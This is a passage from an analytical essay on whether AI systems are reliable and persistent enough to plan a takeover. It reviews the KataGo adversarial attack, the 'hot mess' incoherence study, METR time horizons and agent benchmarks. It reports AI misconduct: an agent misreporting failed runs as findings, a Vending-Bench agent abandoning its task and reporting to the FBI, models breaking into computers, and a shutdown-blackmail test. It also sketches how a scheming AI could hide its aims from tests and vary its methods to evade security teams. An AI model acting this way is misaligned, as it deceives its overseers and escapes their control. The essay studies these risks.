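For a while, AI seemed to be an extreme case of skill that depends on familiar conditions. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human. Their program, which human amateurs could beat, won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo. In the best-known version of the attack, it got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo failed to detect the danger until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, learned the attack and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a top program.

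KataGo had played millions of games against itself but had never needed to learn about this kind of position. Its developers added examples of the attack to its training. In 2024 members of the same research group tested this and two other defences, and newly trained attackers still won most of their games against all three.

Language models seemed to have a similar weakness in arithmetic. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues looked inside several models as they did short sums and found a "bag of heuristics" instead of a general method. Many parts of the network each responded to one simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range, and together they usually pushed the model towards the right number.

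Later work found more order in how models add. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that some models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral and add two numbers by combining their positions. The same year, Anthropic found that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated the total and, in parallel, worked out the last digit exactly. By then, many models could also write a short program to do the sum. Enough heuristics, combined in the right way, can cover nearly every case, so they differ less from a general method than the terms suggest. The Go attack is better evidence of a lasting weakness, because the weakness remained after attempts to remove it.

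### Problems nobody had solved

An AI that only has habits for familiar problems should do badly at problems that nobody has solved. In November 2026 a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, avoids solving the same problem.

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of some on-off switches meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves up to three switches. If the hypothesis were true, the work needed in the hardest cases would grow exponentially, so that adding some fixed number of switches would always double it. The new algorithm's work grows more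 slowly. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the result came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input.

Memory can't explain these results, because there was no existing proof to remember. The 3-SAT result is particularly hard to reconcile with the view that AI only repeats what experts taught it. Computer scientists had based many other results on the assumption that no such algorithm existed, so a system that only followed the field's habits would have had good reason not to look for one.

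The results do depend on inherited knowledge, as all mathematics does, and the AI may have found them by combining known techniques in a new way. Human mathematicians often work like this too. Grace gives a more useful reason for caution, which is that in mathematics the whole of society can be only as good as its best individual. Suppose several people can solve problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve a 10. The first AI to solve a 10 has overtaken all of humanity, but it may be only slightly better than the best mathematician. By contrast, thousands of people of ordinary ability can work together to build a bomb or run a war, which no genius could do alone.

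### From proofs to politics

Mathematics easily meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions. The rules never change, an AI can practise on millions of problems, and it can use a checker such as Lean to find out immediately whether a proof works. Luck is also useful in mathematics, because a proof found by luck is as valid as any other, whereas the winner of the coin-tossing contest had nothing to teach anyone. Suppose an AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving a theorem on each try. After 5,000 independent tries, it is over 99 per cent likely to have produced at least one correct proof, which the checker will identify.

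An AI with a 1 in 1,000 chance of overthrowing a government can't rely on repeated attempts. Its first failure would probably warn everyone, and people might switch it off before it could try again. Its opponents would also learn, just as a general who has lost to a new tactic prepares for it next time. Theorems don't change between attempts at a proof. The Go attackers also had an easier job than most generals, because they could play as many games as they liked against an unchanging copy of KataGo.

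Practising in a simulation would help an AI only if the simulated people behaved like real ones. Winning a thousand war games against unrealistic opponents might make its judgement worse, as experience did to the typhoid doctor's.

Still, some parts of a takeover give quick feedback, more like mathematics than political forecasting. A hacker knows within seconds whether a stolen password works, and an AI could practise breaking into its own test computers. Short conversations also show fairly quickly what persuades people. If AI skills are as uneven as human ones, an AI might be excellent at break-ins and fraud but no good at predicting what a parliament will do next spring.

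People are also bad at predicting the distant future, and Tetlock's results suggest that governments would be guessing too. An AI only has to do better than its opponents. Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he landed and improvised much of his plan. An AI that thinks fifty times as fast as a human could revise its plan after every surprise, often before its opponents had finished discussing what had happened. But it would still have to wait for elections, harvests and factory construction, so it would get few chances to learn how its longest plans turn out.

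The AI might also fail to notice that it lacked the necessary skill. Kahneman and Klein warn that people's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, because using a bad rule of thumb can feel exactly like using real skill. If AI systems share this fault, a system that had been right about ten thousand theorems might be just as confident in its plan for a coup, and attempt it years too early.

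## When AI systems fail, do they pursue a wrong goal or behave inconsistently?

An AI that attempts a coup years too early is pursuing a goal badly, but other failures don't come from pursuing a goal. Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. People who doubt that AI systems are reliable agents expect failures more like this meltdown than like a takeover, which would require an AI to pursue the same wrong goal consistently.

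Hägele and colleagues gave AI models the same tasks many times and checked whether the errors repeated, to find out whether pursuing a wrong goal or behaving inconsistently is more common. Most of the team worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. The team included Sohl-Dickstein, whose 2023 survey had suggested that more intelligent things are less coherent.

### Bias and variance

A bathroom scale that always shows two kilograms too much has a bias. A scale that is right on average but shows a different weight every time has variance. Statisticians split the average squared error of such a system into two parts:

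error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the system's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

The score is 0 if the system makes exactly the same error every time, and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

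Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong answer, and we score each run 0 if right and 1 if wrong. If the system is wrong in a share p of its runs, its average score is p. Its bias² is then p² and its variance is p(1 − p), and the two add up to p, the error rate.

| Wrong runs out of 30 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
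| 3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.97 |

In this case error-incoherence equals 1 minus the error rate, so a more accurate system always scores as more incoherent. A system that fails 3 times in 30 scores 0.9 and one that fails every time scores 0, even though the first would be better for carrying out a long plan.

The table is only an illustration. Hägele and colleagues do use squared error for coding tasks, where they mark each of a program's tests as passed or failed and add up the results. But their main measure, for multiple-choice questions, works with probabilities. Let f be the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers in one run, and let f̄ be the average of these over all runs. (It is a geometric average, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.) Then:

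average of −log f(right answer) = −log f̄(right answer) + average of KL(f̄ ‖ f)

The left side is the error. On the right, the first term replaces bias² and the second replaces variance. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a whole set of questions, the ratio is the total variance divided by the total error.

### The experiments

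In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, all of which can reason at length before they answer. To study the effect of size, they mainly used Qwen3, a family of Chinese models with up to 32 billion weights. They collected at least 30 samples per question. For the multiple-choice tests, they also changed the worked examples before the question, so that the variance would include sensitivity to irrelevant context.

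The questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge in 57 subjects. For coding, the models had to fix 500 real software problems, 30 times each, with up to 250 messages per attempt. Other questions concerned safety, for example whether the model would accept changes to its goals. On one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers in almost every sample. The team chose this case because it was one of the most extreme in the data.

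The models also answered the safety questions in their own words. These answers have no single correct wording, so measuring bias makes little sense. Instead, a separate program turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the team measured how much these lists differed from one another.

### Longer reasoning goes with more scattered errors

On every task, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Sohl-Dickstein calls this relationship "extremely robust". The arithmetic of the worked example can't explain it, because the models were less accurate on the questions they spent longest on, and in that example lower accuracy would lower their incoherence scores.

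The obvious explanation is difficulty. People also take longer over hard problems, and when a problem is too hard for them they guess, so their errors are scattered. A harder chemistry question gives a model more chances to make mistakes but no new reason to pursue a wrong goal. So we should expect the scattered share of its errors to grow as questions get harder, whatever goals it has.

Hägele and colleagues tried to rule this out by splitting each science question's runs into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer runs. Coding attempts with more actions than usual showed the same pattern.

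*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) points out that this could still be due to the questions. Perhaps a short, plausible argument can lead to only one or two of the four answers to a physics problem, while a long argument can lead to any of them. Any solver's answers would then vary more on longer attempts, so the experiment would not show anything special about these models. This is a gap in the explanation, but it matters less for prediction. If long arguments offer more ways to go wrong, so do long plans, and an AI plotting a takeover would face the same difficulty.

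Another result makes it doubtful that longer reasoning itself makes errors more incoherent. Developers can set how much reasoning a model may do, and when the team raised this budget, error-incoherence fell slightly rather than rising for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Unusually long runs may instead occur because a model that has already gone wrong often keeps reasoning.

Averaging several answers reduces variance, as statistical theory predicts. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging E answers cut the variance to 1/E of its original size and left the bias unchanged. For the system in the worked example that fails 3 times in 30, averaging nine runs would cut the variance from 0.09 to 0.01 and leave bias² at 0.01, so its error-incoherence would fall from 0.9 to 0.5.

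Averaging nine attempts is easy with exam answers but often impossible with actions, such as sending an email. An AI can still draft a plan nine times before it acts and look for steps on which the drafts disagree, so the remedy is more useful to an AI that plans carefully than to one that acts at once.

### Do larger models fail less consistently?

The results on model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues sorted the MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. On the easy questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest fifth, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. It also rose with size on the hardest group of questions for Gemma 3 models, but not for Llama 3 models.

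The abstract nevertheless emphasises that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that in most of the experiments coherence stayed the same or improved with size. For Gemma 3 on MMLU, error-incoherence fell in four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein replies that the conclusion depends on how one weighs the experiments, because two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison show a clear rise in incoherence with intelligence. But one of those two is his own survey of people's opinions, and the other uses tiny models that only solve a mathematical exercise. The third setting, where the results were mixed, is the only one that uses real language models.

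Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more basic problem in the formula. When each run produces a single letter, the geometric average puts almost all its weight on the model's most common answer. If that answer is correct, the bias nearly vanishes and the formula counts all the remaining error as variance. They scored made-up examples with the original code, and a model that answers correctly 8 times out of 9 gets the maximum score of 1.000, while one that gives the same wrong answer 8 times out of 9 gets 0.125.

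This affects whole tests too. Suppose a small model answers ten questions 30 times each. It always gives the same wrong answer to five of them, and gets each of the others right 24 times out of 30. That makes 180 errors, of which only 30 differ from its usual answer, so its score is about 0.17. A larger model always gets the first five right, and gets each of the others right 27 times out of 30. It makes only 15 errors and changes its answer half as often as the small model. Yet its score is about 1, because every error differs from its usual answer.

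The formula doesn't always force the score up, as the easy questions show. Large models may repeat the few errors they still make on those questions, perhaps because the official answer is wrong. But the formula makes a rising score very poor evidence that larger models behave more erratically.

Graham and colleagues therefore measured consistency on the hardest fifth of MMLU in four other ways, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model fails a question it usually gets right. By all four measures, the largest model in each of the three families was more consistent than the smallest. They found the same on GPQA.

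Hägele and colleagues could fairly reply that they wanted to know what kind of errors remain, and that the alternatives partly measure how many there are. But the number of errors matters a lot for a takeover. An AI that must complete a hundred steps needs a low chance of failure at each one, and it gains nothing if its few failures are all alike. The re-measured data favour the defenders of the takeover scenario on this point.

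### Models that imitate an optimiser

The tiny models come from an experiment in which Hägele and colleagues tested whether a model learns the right goal before it learns to pursue it reliably. They trained models with between 47,000 and 5 million weights to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The surface was a four-dimensional bowl, much steeper in some directions than in others. The models learned from about 20,000 recorded descents to predict the next step from the current position. Each model then had to descend on its own for 2,048 steps, starting each step where the last one had ended, so small mistakes could add up.

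As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The larger ones finished in positions that centred more closely on the right point but were still scattered around it. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to keep up long sequences of actions. (Each model always took the same step from the same position, so the variance here is between different starting points, not between repeated runs.)

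RobertM objects that the small models missed the target because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were pursuing a different goal. Similarly, a model that always gives the wrong boiling point for a chemical in the exam questions has a strong bias but no hidden aim. All the recorded descents led towards the right point, so nothing in the experiment pushed the models towards another goal. The experiment does show that even a model trained on a single, simple objective can struggle to stay on course for thousands of steps.

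Sohl-Dickstein defends the use of such small models by pointing to scaling laws, which are regular trends in how error falls as models grow. Current progress in AI rests on these laws, and they often hold from toy systems to the largest models. He expects measurements of this sort to predict the errors of a superintelligence better than thought experiments do, and he is right that thought experiments have a weak record. But scaling laws are trusted because they have predicted total error. A law about what kind of error remains would need its own evidence, and so far the trend in real language models changes direction with the difficulty of the questions.

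Hägele and colleagues also return to Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 argument that pursuing a single goal is a very strong constraint, because very few of the ways a complex system could behave satisfy it. RobertM answers with an argument he got from Claude Opus 4.5, that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare among all possible systems, yet training produces them. Sohl-Dickstein accepts this and thinks it supports his argument, because developers have to work to produce every useful property, including steady pursuit of a goal.

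They disagree about whether developers are doing that work. RobertM says that the large AI companies are putting great effort into building systems that can solve very hard problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein thinks this confuses two things, because companies train their models to make fewer errors of any kind, not to change how the remaining errors divide into bias and variance. Even so, a company that wants an AI to finish a two-week project has to remove a lot of variance.

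### The trouble with the word "incoherence"

In ordinary English, an incoherent person makes no sense and can't carry out a plan. RobertM mainly objects that the paper and the blog post announcing it used "incoherent" in its technical sense but drew conclusions that depend on the ordinary one. He imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. By the formula, this model is almost perfectly incoherent, even though it hardly ever makes a mistake. A superintelligence that completely dominated humanity could get a similar score.

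The team conceded much of this. One member replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that something like "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The same member listed other kinds of coherence the team had not studied, such as how few errors a model makes and whether the errors within a single run resemble each other, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post, which he said the team had put together much more hastily than the paper.

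In the revised versions, Hägele and colleagues use the term "error incoherence" and say that its relationship with intelligence is inconsistent. They also narrowed the blog post heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to a claim about errors. Their conclusion has changed less. In the abstract on their conference listing, they still predict a future in which AIs sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

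Sohl-Dickstein also defends the idea behind the measure. He argues that if RobertM's imaginary model did pursue a goal nobody had trained it to pursue, the goal would probably differ between instances and change over time, which would leave humans in a much better position. In the "AI 2027" scenario, the 300,000 copies of Agent-4 could hardly conspire if each failed in a different way.

The measure also matters because many people who expect a takeover think AI will become very good at achieving goals before developers learn to control which goals it pursues. Such an AI would know the best route to its wrong goal and would usually take it, so its failures should look alike. If advanced AIs turn out to fail mostly in inconsistent ways, that is some evidence against this fear.

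It is weak evidence, though, because the measure compares separate runs and ignores how steadily the AI behaves within each one. Suppose an AI adopts a different unwanted project every time it starts, then works on it single-mindedly for a month. It would score as highly incoherent, but each run could still do great harm. Varied behaviour can also be deliberate. An AI trying to get past a security team might choose a different method every time so that the team can't predict what it will do.

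RobertM adds that the paper more or less rules out by assumption deceptive schemers, AIs that hide their aims as Bostrom's does during its covert preparation. Sohl-Dickstein disagrees, because a schemer consistently causes an outcome people don't want, which is what bias means. That is true once the schemer acts. Before then, if it answered every test question as well as it could, its only measurable bias would come from what it didn't know, and its score would look the same as a harmless model's.

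### Goals that training gets wrong

The most important limit on the conclusion comes from Hägele and colleagues themselves. They divide bias into two parts:

bias = bias from the training goal + bias in the training goal

The first part is the gap between the model's average behaviour and what training rewarded. The second is the gap between what training rewarded and what the developers intended. The second part was close to zero in the experiments, because a science question has a right answer and a program either passes its tests or fails them.

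Most valuable work isn't like that. Suppose a company trains an AI to sell insurance and rewards it for every policy sold. A clumsy model will sell badly in many ways. As it improves, it will mislead customers more reliably, because that sells policies. Its variance will shrink, and so will the gap between its behaviour and what the reward favours. But the gap between what the reward favours and what the company wanted won't shrink, so it will account for a growing share of the error.

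Hägele and colleagues worry about this. They expect that where developers specify goals badly, the second part of the bias will dominate as models become more capable. They therefore recommend more research on badly chosen goals and on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the job. Their prediction of industrial accidents thus applies to goals that an AI picks up by chance. It is little reassurance when the investor tells an AI to maximise a company's profits for twenty years, because that AI could do serious damage by pursuing the goal it was given.

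### Newer models

Another part of Graham and colleagues' work comes closest to a replication on newer models, although it uses a different measure. They think that studies of consistency often mistake harmless variation for incoherence, because a model may interpret an ambiguous question differently each time or have no preference between the answers. For example, models' answers varied when earlier researchers made them choose which country's citizens to save, but when another team added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

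Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 questions that are short, clear and hard to be indifferent about. One asks whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Another asks what the model would do if it found a way to copy itself beyond its developers' control. Each model answered every question 20 times, and another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the answers into groups that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. From the share p of answers in each group, they calculated an entropy:

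H = −Σ p log p

H is 0 if all 20 answers are compatible and 0.69 if they split evenly between two positions. Raising e to the power of H gives the effective number of positions, which is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second.

They tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, all newer than any in the original study. The average was 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible for 71 to 94 per cent of the questions. These models do not change their basic stance every time somebody asks, at least on questions with a clear answer.

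Models that researchers had deliberately misaligned were much less consistent. Some of the best-known laboratory examples of misaligned AI come from fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, such as computer code with hidden security flaws. GPT-4.1 describes itself the same way every time, but after fine-tuning on flawed code it gave five incompatible accounts of who it was, and it averaged about 2.4 positions per question across the whole test. Another version, trained on harmless facts that together match Hitler's biography, often claimed to be Hitler, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?"

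These models are poor stand-ins for an AI like Sable, which holds one secret aim for years. Their inconsistency may come from the narrow training rather than from bad aims, so they may not show that misaligned AIs are inconsistent in general. Graham and colleagues trained two other models on politically slanted answers about economics, and these became as consistent as the original GPT-4.1 once the training included an equal number of ordinary examples. The team ran only a few such trials. Two of the least consistent models had also become noticeably worse at school mathematics, so general damage may explain part of their behaviour.

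The good results for the newer models have limits too. Developers train their models to give particular answers about drunk driving and escaping from control, so one would expect the most consistency on these questions. Twenty samples will also usually miss rare behaviour. If a model gave a dangerous answer once in a thousand runs, there would be only a 2 per cent chance of seeing it in 20 runs, but if 300,000 copies each answered once, about 300 would give it. The models also answered single questions without any tools, and an AI that gives the same sensible answer 20 times could still lose track of an ordinary project that takes several hours.

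## How well do today's AI agents keep to a long task?

Whether an agent finishes a long task depends as much on noticing its mistakes as on avoiding them. A project that takes several hours might have 20 steps. If an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and a single mistake ruins the project, it will finish only about 36 per cent of the time. If it catches and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, only one step in 200 ruins the project, and it will finish about 90 per cent of the time. With repairs, it could do about as well on 200 steps as it did on 20 without them.

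### Measuring tasks by human time

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It pays professionals, mostly in software and cybersecurity, to do the task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts success from task length. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

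A two-hour horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can do, based on how long the task takes people. It is often misread as the time an AI can work alone, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon doesn't cover every two-hour job, because METR's tasks are self-contained, a program can score them, and the people who do them, like new hires, have no background in the project. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because none of them depends on the others.

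The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success four times in five. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent horizon for the models of the time. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of two hours and 17 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

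Some of these failures probably happen because the agent can't do the task, not because it loses track of what it is doing. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks it always failed were most likely too hard for it.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

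Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple rule that fits METR's early data fairly well. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human minutes. Its success rate then falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample, and its 50 per cent horizon T is its half-life:

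chance of success = 2^(−t/T)

If an agent fails at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task squares its chance of success. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. To succeed 80 per cent of the time, it would need tasks of about 19 minutes, and for 99 per cent, tasks of less than a minute. Ord thought this pattern suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. METR's human testers did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would imply. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which would imply about 6 per cent at 12 hours, but their success rate there was still above 20 per cent.

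Early in 2026 Gus Hamilton tested the rule by fitting a more flexible curve:

chance of success = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the scale, and k describes how the failure rate changes. If k is 1 the rate is constant, and if k is below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were around 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that the constant rate was probably wrong. This table applies the three values to workers who all have a 50 per cent horizon of one hour:

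| Length of task | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

On a ten-hour task, the AI agent is about sixty times as likely to succeed as Ord's first rule predicts, but much less likely to succeed than a person with the same horizon. Ord warns that estimates at the extremes are very uncertain. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and predicts a 99 per cent horizon twenty times as long as Hamilton's does.

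A success rate that falls more slowly as tasks get longer doesn't show that agents get steadier as they work. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, and an agent has a 90 per cent chance of getting through each hour of them. The other half are hard, and its chance is 10 per cent an hour. It will complete 50 per cent of one-hour tasks, 41 per cent of two-hour tasks and 33 per cent of four-hour tasks. The success rate falls more and more slowly, although the agent's hourly chance of failing never changes within a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's and Hamilton's, however precise, cannot even rule out a failure rate that rises during a task.

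Running the same task several times helps separate the difficulty of the task from bad luck. Zhao cites another team that used METR's repeated runs to do this and found values of k above 1, which would mean that agents become more likely to fail as they go on. But this method assumes that the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested that assumption in four experiments, giving two openly available models a task and a version with twice as many steps. In every experiment, the models were less accurate on the shared first steps when the task was longer. Most of the effect may come from the longer lists that the models had to read.

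The task was artificial, but the result suggests that an agent's success on a long task can't be calculated simply from its reliability on short ones, because an agent that is 95 per cent reliable on a short job may be less reliable from the first step of a long one. How fast success falls also depends on the kind of task. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which covers 10,664 runs, success fell fastest on a cipher task, where one wrong edit near the start spoils every later step, however well the model reasons afterwards.

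### From an hour to a working week

According to METR (2026), the 50 per cent horizon in its original data doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The best model in that data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Progress has since been faster than even people close to the work expected. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Less than two months later, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

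METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a week is Astra's 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon is still four to six times shorter, Astra would be fairly dependable on tasks of about one working day.

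The exact lengths are less reliable than the trend. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. As of January, METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, and in May it warned that its test could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The November update adds much longer tasks, but their human times are also estimates.

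ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. But a plausible systematic error in those human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

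Agents' time horizons also appear much shorter outside the test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At 80 per cent success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. METR would expect a gap, since it has found that agents do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Its November update included such work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

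### Real jobs

Epoch AI tests models on work that its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grades the results as it would an employee's. In October 2026 the best two models met 65 per cent of its requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this is still a fail, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. In one task GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set the limit on the length of their output too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

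A second round in November covered six models, including newer ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of them met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 met 82 per cent of the requirements on average. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. These habits undermine the repairs that long tasks depend on, because an agent can't fix nine in ten of its mistakes if it takes them for discoveries or thinks its first draft is the best available.

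AI agents have improved much faster at paid freelance work. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. An agent's score is the share of projects in which evaluators judge its work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

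A low score on the index doesn't necessarily mean that an agent gave up. According to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, 45.6 per cent of failures in the original study involved work below a professional standard, while 35.7 per cent involved incomplete or malformed files. An agent that loses track of its task halfway through would mostly produce incomplete or malformed files. An agent that works persistently on a logo can still fail because the result looks unprofessional.

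Running a business is a more direct test of staying on course, because the work has no natural end. In Vending-Bench, a simulation that Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs released in 2025, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. It has to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with about $2,200 on average, but its worst run lost money. In one run, a small mistake about a date led it to abandon the goal of making money. It wrongly believed that a delivery had arrived, could not find the goods, decided to close the business, and then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

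The second version, from November 2025, lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who try to overcharge. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led at first with about $5,500, and by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000. These agents could keep a business going for a year, but they were still far from running it well.

### Working without an employer

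The objection that AI systems are too erratic to keep at a long task has weakened considerably since early 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares's fictional AI, Sable, needs three years for its plan. Three years of work for one person is about 150 working weeks, and a one-week horizon would reach that length in a little over two years if it doubled every 3.6 months. This extrapolates far beyond what METR has measured, and an even chance of success is too unreliable for a takeover. Still, the trend makes today's limits on persistence a weak reason to expect safety for long.

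All these agents, however, were working on tasks that people had given them. The instructions stay in the model's input, the surrounding software keeps prompting it to continue, and the people running the test pay for the computing. An AI with a secret aim would have to keep it while thousands of its instances worked on other people's jobs, with no instructions to remind them. Time horizons don't measure this ability, because a model could finish a week of programming without ever forming such an aim, or could form one and lose it when the next job began.

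The tests also include very little opposition, which would leave an agent less time to repair its mistakes. Suppose opponents discover half of the mistakes made by the agent from the first calculation and stop it before it can repair them, while it still repairs nine in ten of the rest. Its chance of completing 20 steps falls from 90 per cent to about 57 per cent, even though it is just as skilled.

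## Have AI systems pursued aims their operators did not want?

An AI that works for a week on somebody else's project has shown persistence, but a takeover needs an AI with a project of its own. In 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had done things nobody wanted, including breaking into other organisations' computers. Reports of such incidents often blur three different things:

- **Overzealous pursuit of a task:** the system does its assigned job by means its operators would have forbidden. An assistant that has to book a table at a full restaurant might cancel a stranger's reservation.
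- **An aim acquired in training:** the system wants something nobody assigned, such as high scores or staying in operation, and brings that aim to one job after another.
- **An attempt to gain lasting power:** the system collects money, access or copies of itself and tries to stop people from taking them back.

One way to tell these cases apart is by what the system does when its task ends. The overzealous assistant stops if the user cancels dinner. A system with an acquired aim would still have that aim in its next task, and a system seeking lasting power would try to keep any access it had gained.

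### The blackmail experiment

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several companies in fictional workplaces. In the best-known scenario, a model manages a company's email and has instructions to promote American industry. It reads that an executive plans to shut it down at 5 p.m. that day and replace it with a model that has different goals. Other emails show that the executive is having an affair.

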